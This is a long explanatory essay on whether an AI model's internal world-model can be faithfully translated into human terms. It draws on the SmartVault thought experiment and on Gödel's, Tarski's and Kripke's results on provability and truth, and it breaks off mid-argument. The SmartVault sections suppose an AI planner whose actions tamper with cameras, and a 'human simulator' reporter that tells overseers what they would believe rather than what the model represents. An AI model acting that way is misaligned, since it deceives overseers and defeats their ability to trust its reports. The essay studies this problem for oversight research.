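# Can an AI model's world-model be translated faithfully into human concepts? What the formal limits show

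## What a faithful translator would have to do

A modern AI model is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted by an automatic training process. As the network runs, it produces more numbers, called its internal activity. Some patterns in that activity, called representations, carry information about things outside the machine. The model's world-model is the part of its internal state and computation that represents how the world is and what will happen. An engineer can print out every number in it and still not know what they mean. The engineer would therefore want a translator, a procedure that takes the internal state and a question in human terms and returns an answer.

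Some people argue that no such translator can be complete or fully verified, based on three theorems of mathematical logic: Gödel's on what formal systems can prove, Tarski's on defining truth, and Rice's on what one program can decide about another. Whether these theorems apply depends on the translator's job, and people use the word "translator" for two different jobs. An imaginary vault with a diamond in it helps to tell them apart.

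### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagined the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators built to keep a diamond safe from thieves. No person knows how to work all the actuators, so an AI system does it. The system's core is a predictor, a network that takes a camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system runs the predictor on many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would rate best.

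Footage can look fine when the diamond is gone, because an action sequence might swap the stone for a fake or feed the camera a false picture. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to depend on them, because a sufficiently capable planner might find a way around those too. If a thief takes the diamond and the camera still shows one, the predictor can only predict that footage correctly if its computation somehow reflects the tampering. They therefore proposed a second output, called a reporter, that acts as a translator by using the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

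To say what a good reporter would do, they supposed that the predictor works by inference in a Bayes net, a diagram of variables joined by arrows in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. The predictor fixes the variables it has been given (the first part of the video and the actions), works out probabilities for all the others, and reads off the second part of the video. The person who judges the footage also has a Bayes net, with different variables. That person sees both parts of the video and the actions, infers the rest, and answers from whichever variables the question concerns. Real networks are surely messier, but the simplification is fair because a reporter that fails in so simple a case is hard to trust in a complicated one.

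Two reporters are now possible.

The direct translator answers from what the predictor itself represents. It computes each of the human's variables as a function of the predictor's variables. Suppose the predictor has one variable for every position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever occupies that position. The human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "in a robber's pack". The function searches the positions for the diamond, then looks up which of the human's values covers that position.

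The human simulator gives the answer a human judge would believe, given what the judge can see. It takes only the actions and the real and predicted footage from the predictor, then applies the human's own inference to them.

A numerical example from Christiano and colleagues shows how far a direct translator's answer can differ from a human simulator's. A robber will take the diamond unless the system stops him. The planned actions include a step that looks innocuous, such as repeatedly accessing one location in computer memory, but often corrupts the camera. The predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to a successful defence, so the camera will show a diamond about half the time. The person doesn't understand the significance of the memory step, and considers tampering and a successful defence equally good explanations of a reassuring picture. The direct translator therefore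 gives the diamond a 1% chance of being safe, while the human simulator gives it 25%, because the person would attribute half of the 50% chance of a reassuring picture to a successful defence.

They also worked out an exact version in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. Here the predictor's internal state is a probability distribution over whole histories of the grid. People in this world observe only totals of live cells over large blocks, and they think in terms of objects, each of which is really a particular pattern of cells. For the question "what is the probability that object *o* is at place *l* at time *t*?", the direct translator computes

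$$\sum_{h} P_{\text{AI}}(h)\cdot[\text{the cell pattern of } o \text{ occurs in } h \text{ at } (l,t)]$$

where *h* runs over histories and the bracket is 1 if the statement holds and 0 if it doesn't. The human simulator computes

$$\sum_{h} P_{\text{AI}}(h)\cdot P_{\text{human}}(o \text{ at } (l,t) \mid \text{totals observed in } h).$$

Both formulas use the predictor's probabilities, but the last factor is a fact about cells in the first and an observer's opinion in the second. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on training language models under oversight of varying quality, still uses both terms in this sense.

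### Faithful answers and true answers

A translator is faithful if its answers state what the model represents, whether or not the model is right. The direct translator is faithful by construction but not always correct.

Suppose a human operator, testing the vault, swaps the diamond for a fake using a trick that fools both the camera and the predictor. The predictor's internal state still represents a diamond on the pedestal, so when asked "Is the diamond still there?" the direct translator answers yes, which is faithful to the predictor but false. Christiano and colleagues briefly mention this as a training problem, because training the reporter on the operator's knowledge will penalise the direct translator for reporting the predictor's state correctly. An answer can also be true without being faithful. When the diamond is in plain view, the human simulator correctly answers yes, but only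 by guessing what a viewer would believe. It would give the same answer if the predictor represented an empty pedestal behind a doctored image.

To discover the operator's trick, someone has to open the vault and test the stone. Nothing in the network could have revealed it, because the network's model of the vault was wrong. A translated statement becomes a verified fact only after an independent check like this one, or a proof. Reporting what the model represents is therefore a separate job from establishing that it is true, and a theorem that limits one may not limit the other. Arguments from Gödel in particular tend to treat a limit on establishing truth as a limit on reporting.

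The first job depends on the word "represents", which is imprecise. Christiano and colleagues had no formal definition of what a model knows, so they listed symptoms: the question should concern something definite in the world, with effects that people roughly understand; some feature of the model's computation should track that thing reliably; and the model should perform better because it does. When all the symptoms were present, they were willing to say that the model knew, though human judgment had the final say. They also considered only questions whose right answer would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what had happened, such as "Did a thief swap the diamond for a fake?" They set aside cases where the right answer is unclear, such as a thief replacing the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years.

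### Whether there is anything to translate

The SmartVault has a predictor because its designers put one there. Many AI systems choose actions without such a component. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require explicit representations, because a system can use the world as its own best model. If he was right about advanced systems, a translator might have nothing to translate.

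*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem against that possibility. The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, where every state can be reached from every other and the probability of moving from state *s* to state *s′* after action *a* never changes. The agent observes the state fully, has at least two actions, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Its goals are built from instructions such as "reach this state eventually" or "be in that state at the next step", which can be put in sequence and joined by "or". The depth *n* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, where δ is its failure rate.

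For any such agent with *n* greater than 1, the agent's choices alone determine an estimate of every transition probability *P* in its world, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose we want the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to *s′*. We give the agent a goal it can achieve in either of two ways: at most *k* of the next twenty attempts lead to *s′*, or more than *k* do. Its first move commits it to one of these, and a competent agent picks the more likely one. We raise *k* from zero and note where the choice switches. If the true probability is 0.35, the switch comes at around seven, so our estimate is 7/20. The switching point is less clear when the agent sometimes errs, which is why δ appears in the bound.

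For example, with a failure rate of 0.1 and a true probability of 0.3, the probability can be recovered to within about 0.23 from goals of depth 10 and about 0.07 from goals of depth 100. The agent has to be competent at long-range goals, because Richens and colleagues showed in a second theorem that nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for goals it must meet at the very next step. They also tried the method on trained agents in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's conditions, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank with goal depth *n* at the rate of the bound, roughly as one over the square root of *n*.

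Two of the conditions, that the agent never randomises and that it observes everything, look unrealistic. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both, provided the failure rate stays below one half. Cifuentes points out that the extended theorem covers even a world in which every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states, and so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals refer only to observations, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. The SmartVault's plans are rated from camera footage, so this theorem cannot guarantee that the system tracks the diamond itself. The reason to think it does is the earlier argument that footage of a sophisticated theft is hard to predict without tracking the theft.

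The theorem also provides less than a translator needs. Richens and colleagues recover a model from the agent's behavior without looking at its internal activity, so they show that the agent contains the information, but not where or in what form. The recovered model approximates the world's true dynamics. To recover the agent's own model, including its errors, they must instead assume that the agent acts nearly optimally according to that model. They make no claim about how the agent uses the model or what it "knows".

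The permitted error can be larger than the probability of a rare event. If a transition happens once in a thousand tries, the permitted error at depth 100 and failure rate 0.1 is about 0.005, nearly five times the transition's probability. An agent may therefore satisfy every condition and have learned nothing about that transition, and a new way of fooling a camera could well be this rare. The questioner also poses goals in terms of the world's states, so the two sides already share a vocabulary, and establishing one is most of a translator's work.

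### Four questions for every case

There is good reason to expect that capable models hold something worth translating, though this hasn't been proved for real systems. Whether anyone can translate it depends on four questions, and a translator can fall short on any of them. The residue is whatever even the best translator leaves out, leaves ambiguous or cannot verify.

Christiano and colleagues conceded that they could not say in general which functions would translate the predictor's variables into the human's, or why such functions should exist. Their hunch was that both sets of variables predict well because both correspond to the same reality, so a translation could go from the predictor's variables to reality, and from reality to the human's variables. This works in the Game of Life, because every object in the human's model is a known pattern of cells. But when a model tracks something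 people have no concept for, there may be no human variable to map it to, and that part of the world-model stays untranslated.

Two translators might fit everything anyone has observed about a network and still disagree about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues saw this danger in reading a network's internals directly, because if "diamond" is a very complicated function of those internals, the structure researchers hope to see can come more or less from the translator rather than the network. The remaining problem is then an ambiguity that more data of the same kind won't remove.

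Even if the direct translator exists and is the only correct one, training may still produce the human simulator, because the two give the same answers, and so get the same score, on every example that the human judge labels correctly. Also, few developers will use a method that needs far more computation than training the original model. If the right translator isn't found, the untranslated residue is everything it would have reported that the one we have does not.

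*Can anyone check it?* Even someone with the right translator needs reason to believe it is right, which means comparing its answers with the network. Checking whether the answers are true is a separate task that requires looking in the vault or producing a proof. An answer can be both faithful and true but remain unverified because no available method can check it. Gödel's theorems concern the case where the missing check is a proof.

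## Gödel's theorems and the truths a verifier cannot prove

A formal system is a set of axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, together with rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A computer must be able to check whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step follows the rules, and therefore whether a list of statements is a proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation.

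Robinson arithmetic is a very weak system with seven axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication. Peano arithmetic, or PA, adds induction, which says that if something is true of zero, and is true of n + 1 whenever it is true of n, then it is true of every number. ZFC, the standard set theory, is strong enough for all ordinary mathematics.

Kurt Gödel published two theorems about such systems in 1931. The first, as strengthened by J. Barkley Rosser, is that any consistent formal system *F* containing Robinson arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that its language contains a statement that *F* can neither prove nor disprove. The second is that a consistent *F* cannot prove the statement "*F* is consistent". The second theorem requires *F* to contain slightly more arithmetic than the first does, and PA contains more than enough.

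Gödel's first incompleteness theorem needs all of its hypotheses. An inconsistent system is complete because it proves everything. Taking every truth of arithmetic as an axiom also gives a complete system, but no computer could recognise the axioms. The theorem doesn't apply to some useful theories because they can't express enough about whole numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives the examples of Euclidean geometry and the arithmetic of real numbers. Alfred Tarski showed that both are complete and that an algorithm can settle every question in them.

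### How the proof works

Gödel gave every statement and every proof a code number, much as a computer stores a document as a string of zeros and ones. "Number *n* codes a proof of statement *m*" is then a claim about numbers, which a mechanical calculation can check. He constructed a sentence *G* for which *F* proves

$$G \leftrightarrow \text{no number codes a proof of } G \text{ in } F.$$

*F* proves only that *G* and the statement "*G* is unprovable in *F*" have the same truth value, which is all the argument needs. People speak loosely when they describe *G* as a sentence that says it is unprovable.

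Suppose *F* proves *G*. Then some number codes that proof, and *F* can prove this by calculation. But *F* also proves that *G* is true if and only if no such number exists, so *F* proves not-*G* as well and is inconsistent. Therefore, if *F* is consistent, it doesn't prove *G*, so no number codes a proof of *G*, and *G* is true.

Now suppose *F* proves not-*G*, which amounts to "some number codes a proof of *G*". No number does, and *F* can also prove this for 0, for 1, for 2 and so on. That is absurd but not a formal contradiction, so Gödel had to assume a little more than consistency. In 1936 Rosser used a slightly different sentence to prove the result from consistency alone.

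The second theorem comes from carrying out the first half of this argument inside *F*, which gives a proof in *F* of "if *F* is consistent, then *G*". If *F* could also prove its own consistency, it could prove *G*, which we have just ruled out.

### A translator that reports only what it can prove

A cautious translator could output a statement only after proving it in a fixed system *F*, and otherwise answer "cannot tell". If the axioms of *F* are true, this method is sound, meaning it never outputs a falsehood. But it is incomplete, because it will never output *G*, or the statement that *F* is consistent, although both are true. Adding *G* as an axiom produces a new system with a new unprovable sentence, and the same happens after every later addition.

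Suppose the model is a mathematical system whose internal state represents *G* as true. A direct translator can report this in concepts people already have, because *G* is a statement about whole numbers, addition and multiplication. The cautious translator doesn't report *G* because we told it to withhold anything it couldn't prove. *G* is true but has no proof in *F*. This limits verification, but nothing in the argument rules out translating *G*.

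As a limit on verification, the theorem applies only to what one particular system can prove. A stronger system may prove *G*, and people may have convincing grounds for accepting the stronger system. Similarly, the second theorem doesn't make *F*'s consistency unknowable, since mathematicians can prove many systems consistent by other accepted means. If *F* is ZFC, however, proving *G* would require methods beyond today's ordinary mathematics.

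### What running a network proves

Gödel's theorems don't affect most questions about what a network does on a particular input, because a finite computation is itself a proof of its result. Suppose an alarm network has a single unit with two inputs, the number of door sensors that have tripped (*a*) and the number of motion sensors that have tripped (*b*). It outputs 1 if 2*a* + *b* is at least 5, and 0 otherwise. We want to prove that it outputs 1 when *a* = 2 and *b* = 1.

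Write *x*′ for the number after *x*. Robinson arithmetic has the axioms *x* + 0 = *x* and *x* + *y*′ = (*x* + *y*)′, along with *x* × 0 = 0 and *x* × *y*′ = (*x* × *y*) + *x*. The multiplication axioms reduce 2 × 2 to 2 + 2, and the addition axioms then give

$$2+2=(2+1)'=((2+0)')'=(2')'=3'=4.$$

One more addition gives 4 + 1 = 5, which reaches the threshold, so the output is 1. Every step applies an axiom or substitutes equals for equals.

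The proof for a large network is the same except for its length. A network with a billion weights needs about a billion multiplications for each piece of text it produces, so the proof would run to billions of lines. Real networks also round their numbers, but rounding follows a mechanical rule, and if the program draws random numbers, we can count them as part of the input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that every consistent system containing Robinson arithmetic can prove or disprove each individual case of any question that an algorithm can decide. "This network gives output *y* on input *x*" is such a case, and so is "this translator answers yes when given this internal state". Running the translator won't show that "yes" is what the state represents, but that is because "represents" is imprecise, not because some truths are unprovable.

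Some claims about all inputs are still easy to prove. For example, our alarm unit outputs 1 whenever *a* is at least 3, whatever *b* is, because 2*a* is then at least 6. This one line of algebra covers infinitely many inputs. If a claim covers only inputs up to some fixed length, we could in principle test every one, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten words.

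The guarantee no longer holds when inputs can be of any length. Suppose a program takes a text of any length and outputs "yes" if the text is a proof of *G* in *F*, and "no" otherwise. It outputs "no" on every text, and we can prove this for any particular text by running the program. But the claim that it outputs "no" on every text is equivalent to *G*, so *F* cannot prove it. A network with unlimited external memory could carry out the same check, so some true claims of the form "this network never outputs *y*, however long the input" have no proof in *F* either. If such a claim is false, a single run can show this. Real networks run on machines with finite memory, which have only finitely many states. An algorithm could therefore in principle determine what such a machine does on every input, though the calculation may be far too long to carry out.

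"The diamond is in the vault" is an empirical statement. The axioms of arithmetic neither prove nor refute it, and that would be true even if every system of arithmetic were complete. We believe it because of evidence, such as camera footage or a test of the stone. Someone could take the laws of optics and the sensor readings as axioms and derive the diamond's location, and the conclusion would be as reliable as those laws and readings. A translator that required a proof from mathematical axioms could never tell people whether the diamond is in the vault, which is what they most want to know about the SmartVault.

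### Translating one theory into another

The limits described so far apply to what can be proved. Gödel's second theorem also limits translation, in the exact sense that logicians call interpretation.

A theory *S* is interpretable in a theory *T* if we can define the basic concepts of *S*, and the range of objects it covers, in the language of *T* so that every theorem of *S* becomes a theorem of *T*. If *T* is consistent, then *S* must be too, because a contradiction in *S* would become one in *T*. An interpretation need not preserve meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a simple theory of ancestors, which is about people but can be interpreted in arithmetic.

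An interpretation of a theory *S* in a theory *T* is faithful, in the logicians' sense, if *T* proves the translation of a statement only when *S* proves the statement itself. For example, PA contains all the axioms of Robinson arithmetic, so leaving every statement unchanged is an interpretation of Robinson arithmetic in PA. This interpretation isn't faithful, because PA proves that 0 + *x* = *x* for every *x* and Robinson arithmetic doesn't. A reader who reasoned in PA and relied on this interpretation would wrongly attribute that law to Robinson arithmetic.

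Theories about quite different subjects can be faithfully interpreted in each other. *Rigid Theories* (2026) cites a result that PA and a theory of finite sets can each be faithfully interpreted in the other, meaning that a statement is provable in one theory exactly when its translation is provable in the other. But with any pair of interpretations between them, at least one statement translated into the other theory and back is not equivalent to the original.

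### A theory too strong to translate

Feferman's *Arithmetization of metamathematics in a general setting* (1960) made the study of such interpretations precise for theories that include statements about consistency. The central negative result is that PA cannot interpret PA + Con(PA), which is PA with the added statement that PA is consistent.

Gödel's second theorem shows that PA can't prove Con(PA) as it stands. The result about interpretation is stronger because it also rules out every redefinition of "number", "plus" and "times" that would let PA prove the redefined version of the whole stronger theory.

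To see why, suppose PA had such an interpretation, with its own definition of "number". Counting up from the redefined zero would give PA a copy of its ordinary numbers at the beginning of the redefined ones. Con(PA) is the claim that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. If it holds for all the redefined numbers, it holds for the copy, and so for the ordinary numbers. PA would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

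*Slow Consistency*, by Friedman, Rathjen and Weiermann, states the general rule and credits it to earlier work. If *S* and *T* are suitably axiomatised theories that extend PA in the same language, then *S* is interpretable in *T* exactly when *T* proves every theorem of *S* that has the form "every number passes this mechanical check".

However, Feferman proved in the same 1960 paper that PA *can* interpret PA together with the statement that PA is inconsistent. In *My route to arithmetization*, he recalls the logician Per Lindström showing him a much shorter proof. Lindström's proof considers two cases within PA. If PA is inconsistent, the ordinary numbers already satisfy the theory, so nothing needs redefining. If PA is consistent, then by Gödel's second theorem it remains consistent when we add the statement that it is inconsistent, and PA can define a structure in which the enlarged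 theory holds.

This doesn't mean that PA proves itself inconsistent. In the second case, the structure contains extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and one of these extra numbers codes the supposed proof of a contradiction. The translation preserves every theorem but changes what "number" means. Someone who checked only that theorems translate to theorems would accept it.

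The theorem showing that PA + Con(PA) is too strong for PA could show that a model is too strong for its human readers only if what each accepts were the set of theorems of a consistent formal system containing arithmetic. This seems unlikely for either. A network assigns probabilities and can contradict itself, and nobody has a fixed list of axioms from which people derive their beliefs.

The theorem also concerns a stricter kind of translation than a reporter has to produce. An interpretation must turn everything the stronger theory proves into something the weaker theory can already prove, whereas a reporter only has to state what the model represents. A person who accepts just the axioms of PA can understand "PA is consistent", and can accept it as a new axiom if given good reasons. The closest realistic counterpart is a model that relies on an assumption people can't derive from what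 they already believe. The reporter can tell them the assumption, but they still have to decide whether to accept it, which is again a problem of verification.

### Safe, trusted and general

In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) applied Gödel's argument to AI systems instead of formal systems. They consider an AI system that receives a problem and either answers it or abstains. They call the system safe if it never makes a false claim, and trusted if people assume, on whatever grounds, that it is safe. They call it an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that a safe and trusted system cannot be an AGI.

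In the simplest version, an AI system *A* must decide whether a program is well-behaved, meaning that it always halts. Assume that *A* is deterministic and always finishes. We can write a program that runs *A* on the program's own code. If *A* answers "well-behaved", the program loops forever, and otherwise it stops at once.

If *A* answers "well-behaved", the answer is false, so a safe *A* never gives it. The program therefore stops and is well-behaved. Anyone who trusts *A* can follow this short proof, but *A* can't give the answer without making it false. A more complex program extends the result to systems that act at random or sometimes never finish.

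Anybody else can verify the truth that *A* misses here by running the program, watching *A* abstain, and seeing the program stop. This computation is finite, so even Robinson arithmetic proves that the program stops. *A* is at a disadvantage only because the program's behaviour depends on *A*'s answer. A person would be in the same position if a program looped whenever that person called it well-behaved.

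Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from John Lucas and Roger Penrose's argument that Gödel's theorem shows human minds can do what no machine can. They don't claim that human reasoning is superior. A standard objection to the Lucas-Penrose argument is that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound.

In the theorem, the strict definition of safety both prevents *A* from answering and gives the human the premise for the proof. If we require only that *A* be right on 99.99% of the programs people submit, *A* might be wrong about this one. The human can then no longer prove that the program halts, so *A*'s failure to say so no longer disqualifies it as an AGI under the paper's definition.

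The theorem still holds when a margin of error is allowed, if that margin must hold for every program. Panigrahy and Sharan also considered systems that estimate a program's probability of halting and must either come within 0.25 of the true value or abstain. For any such system that always finishes, they constructed a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99 and on which the system always abstains. The theorem does not hold if the system only has to be accurate on average.

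The impossibility also weakens for finite problems, such as whether a program halts within *T* steps. For any *T*, there is a program with a short proof that it doesn't halt within *T* steps, on which a safe and trusted system must answer "don't know" if it runs for at most *T* − *c* steps, where *c* is a fixed constant. With more time, the system can answer correctly, though for large *T* the time needed can be impractically long.

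Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that these are worst cases, and that a safe system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Retraining the system to handle the program it can't handle now doesn't remove the limit, because one can write another such program for the retrained system. They also speculate that problems which call on the AI system itself may not be far-fetched once such systems have general-purpose capabilities.

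A translator could face a similar problem outside mathematics. Suppose a thief can read the translator's answers and will take the diamond tonight if and only if the translator predicts that it will still be there tomorrow. Either prediction would be false, so a translator that must never make a false claim has to abstain. The argument gives no reason to abstain on whether the diamond is on the pedestal now, because that doesn't depend on the answer.

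## Tarski's theorem and questions about the translator's own answers

The thief waits for the translator's prediction and then makes it false, so the translator has no right answer to give. In 1933 the Polish logician Alfred Tarski published a theorem that a language rich enough to describe its own sentences cannot define which of them are true. His proof uses a sentence with the same structure as the thief example. The theorem might seem to make complete verification impossible, since verifying an answer means establishing that it is true.

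### What a definition of truth has to do

Tarski required any definition of "true" to imply that

"snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

The left side is about a sentence, and the right side is about snow. The definition must imply a statement of this form for every sentence in the language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* points out that such a definition is trivial for a language with finitely many sentences, because we can list the true ones. Arithmetic has infinitely many sentences, so we would need a single formula, True(*x*), that holds for exactly the numbers that code true sentences.

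Suppose arithmetic had such a formula. Some formulas contain a blank, such as "*x* is even", and become sentences when we put a number in the blank. With True available, we could write this one:

*D*(*x*): *x* codes a formula with a blank, and putting the number *x* in that blank gives a sentence that is not true.

*D* has a code number of its own, *d*. Put *d* in the blank of *D*. The resulting sentence, *D*(*d*), holds exactly when putting *d* in the blank of the formula coded by *d* gives an untrue sentence. But the formula coded by *d* is *D*, so the sentence in question is *D*(*d*) itself:

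$$D(d) \leftrightarrow \text{not True}(\text{the code of } D(d)).$$

This is an arithmetical version of the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true". Tarski's requirement gives the opposite, that True holds of the code of *D*(*d*) if and only if *D*(*d*). The two can't both hold, so no formula of arithmetic meets the requirement. Replacing "true" with "provable" in this construction gives Gödel's sentence, which isn't contradictory because a sentence can be true without being provable.

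The proof assumes that the language contains "not", that it can describe its own sentences, that every sentence is either true or false, and that a single formula defines truth for the whole language. If we drop only the last requirement, arithmetic can still define truth for sentences of limited depth, where depth is how deeply a sentence nests words like "not", "and" and "for every". For any fixed depth, one formula can define truth for all sentences up to that depth. *Varieties of truth definitions* (2023) notes that these partial definitions exist for the ordinary whole numbers although the full one doesn't. The liar sentence built from a partial definition is too deep for that definition to cover, so no contradiction follows.

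### Describing one language in another

Tarski's remedy was to define truth for a language *L* in a second language, called a metalanguage. The metalanguage must be able to express everything *L* can, describe *L*'s sentences, and draw on some extra strength, usually from set theory. The definition works upwards from the parts of a sentence. For example, "*F* and *G*" is true when *F* is true and *G* is true, and "every number has property *F*" is true when each number has it. Set theory can combine these rules into one formula that defines truth for arithmetic. Defining truth for the metalanguage then takes a third language, and so on.

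A network doesn't store sentences, but we can treat each thing it represents as a claim and ask whether human language could be the metalanguage for these claims. English with mathematics added can describe every number in the network, and it includes set theory. It may still lack equivalents for some of these claims if the model has a concept that people don't. That would be an obstacle to translation, but it has nothing to do with the liar sentence.

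The metalanguage has to be able to express more than *L*, but its users don't have to know more than the model. A weather model may predict tomorrow's pressure at a million places far better than any person could, yet ordinary English can state each prediction, because it is a number attached to a place and a time.

*Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) applies Tarski's theorem to generative models, which produce text or images. It concludes that a system whose internal reasoning is in the language of arithmetic can't define truth for all its own arithmetical sentences. Trained networks probably don't reason in such a language. Even if they did, the theorem would limit the definitions available inside the network, but people outside it could still define truth for those sentences in a stronger language.

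A faithful translator doesn't need a definition of truth for most of its work. To report that the model represents a diamond on the pedestal, it outputs "The diamond is on the pedestal", which doesn't contain the word "true". We need that word for general claims such as "Everything the translator reported today is true", which endorse a set of statements without repeating them. The partial definitions help with these claims because people can't follow sentences of unlimited depth. If all the reports were arithmetical and short enough to read, arithmetic could define truth for them.

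Keeping the two languages apart becomes harder when the model's world includes the translator. A capable predictor in the SmartVault might represent the control room, the people in it and the screen where they read the translator's answers, because all of these affect what happens to the diamond. The translator may then have to report predictions about its own answers.

### "Will you answer no to this question?"

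Suppose the translator must answer yes or no to the question "Will you answer no to this question?" If it answers yes, its answer is false because it didn't answer no. If it answers no, its answer is false because it did. Better training won't help, because neither answer can be correct.

The translator can still be faithful. Suppose the model predicts that the translator will answer no. A faithful translator reports this by answering yes, which makes the prediction wrong. If the model predicts a yes, the faithful answer is no, and the prediction is wrong again. So a translator restricted to yes and no can't answer this question faithfully if the model correctly predicts its answer.

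We can identify other questions like this by how the right answer depends on the answer given. With two possible answers, there are only four patterns.

| Question | Right answer if the translator answers yes | Right answer if the translator answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond on the pedestal? (It is.) | yes | yes |
| Is the camera broken? (It isn't.) | no | no |
| Will you answer yes to this question? | yes | no |
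| Will you answer no to this question? | no | yes |

Only the last pattern leaves the translator without a correct answer. In the third pattern, either answer is correct. The thief's plan turns "Will the diamond be there tomorrow?" into a question that fits the last pattern, although the question doesn't mention the translator.

Questions about where a diamond is now, whether a program crashes on an empty file, or whether it will rain tomorrow normally follow one of the first two patterns. The translator may get them wrong, but its answer doesn't affect the diamond, the program or the weather. A question about a program is an exception if the program runs the translator and does the opposite of what the translator predicts, as in Panigrahy and Sharan's proof.

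We can't find all the troublesome questions by looking at their wording. Saul Kripke's *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975) illustrates this with an example from the Watergate scandal. Jones says that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false. We could normally check this by going through the assertions. But suppose they are evenly divided between true and false, except for one more: "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true." If Jones has said nothing else about Watergate, his claim is true if and only if it is false, whether or not either man has noticed.

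Two translators can have the same problem. We ask translator A, "Will B answer yes to its question?", and we ask B, "Will A answer no to its question?" They cannot both be correct, because A would have to answer yes exactly when B does, and B would have to answer yes exactly when A answers no. If we had asked B about the weather instead, the question to A would have been harmless. A filter on the questions would therefore need information about what else people were asking and what they planned to do with the answers.

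If we allow the translator to answer "cannot tell", it no longer has to answer the original question falsely. When it gives that answer, it hasn't answered "no", so the correct answer is "no", which anyone except the translator can give. *Pointers to Truth* (Gaifman 1992) begins with a similar case. Jack says that what he is saying is nonsense, and Jill agrees that what he just said is nonsense. Jack's remark does seem to be nonsense, but Jill's seems correct even though she is only repeating his verdict. Similarly, a second translator could correctly report what the first one could not.

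### Leaving some sentences without a truth value

Kripke showed that a language can contain its own truth predicate if some sentences are neither true nor false. His construction starts with "true" undefined for every sentence. We can still evaluate sentences that don't contain the word, such as "snow is white". At the next stage we count "snow is white" as true, so the sentence "'Snow is white' is true" is true as well. We then apply "true" to that sentence, and repeat the process.

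We also need rules for combining sentences when some have no value yet. In the rules Kripke used for most of the paper, "*A* or *B*" is true if either part is true, even if the other has no value. It is false if both parts are false, and otherwise it has no value. With these rules, once a sentence has a value, it keeps it, so each stage can only add values. Because the language has a limited set of sentences, eventually a stage adds nothing. Kripke called this a fixed point. At a fixed point, a sentence is true exactly when the claim that it is true is true, and false exactly when that claim is false.

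Kripke called a sentence grounded if it gets a value in this process. Neither the liar sentence nor "This sentence is true" is grounded, but he distinguished the two. We could start the process by declaring "This sentence is true" to be either true or false and still reach a fixed point, whereas no fixed point gives the liar sentence a value.

The construction handles some cases that Tarski's separate languages can't. Suppose Dean says that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon says the same of Dean. In Tarski's scheme, each speaker would need a language above the other's, which is impossible. In the construction, if Dean has said one true thing about Watergate, Nixon's claim is false. If everything else Nixon has said about it is also false, Dean's claim is true. Two translators that check each other's answers could use "true" in this way, and in most cases their verdicts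 would be grounded.

Kripke's process never makes the liar sentence true, so the liar sentence isn't true, but the language can't express this because "The liar sentence is not true" has no value either. We have to step outside the language to say it, and Kripke admitted that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us". For ordinary arithmetic, the process also has to run through more infinite stages than any algorithm can list, so it defines a notion of truth without giving us a program that finds the truths.

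### Assigning probabilities instead

A translator could also answer with a probability. Suppose the thief reads the reported probability that the diamond will still be there tomorrow, and steals it with that probability. A report of 90% would be wrong, because the diamond would then have only a 10% chance of still being there, but a report of 50% would be correct. A correct report exists for any thief whose chance of stealing varies continuously with the report, because the graph of the correct probability against the reported one must somewhere meet the line on which the two are equal.

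It fails if the thief steals whenever the report exceeds 50% and otherwise stays at home. The correct probability then jumps from 100% to 0% without equalling the report. Using probabilities doesn't automatically avoid Tarski's theorem either. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) uses the theorem to show that arithmetic can't define a probability function that gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0. If it could, "has a probability above one half" would define truth for those sentences.

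Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found in 2013 how close a language can come to describing its own probabilities. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents the result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem. The four take a consistent theory, such as ZFC, and add a symbol *P* for the probability of a sentence. They then look for a coherent assignment of actual probabilities, ℙ. Coherent means that ℙ gives probability 1 to the theory's axioms and to logical truths, and that the probability of φ always equals the probability of "φ and ψ" plus that of "φ and not ψ".

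They also want ℙ to be right about itself. Their reflection principle is that, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers *a* and *b*,

$$a<\mathbb{P}(\varphi)<b \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbb{P}\big(a<P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)<b\big)=1.$$

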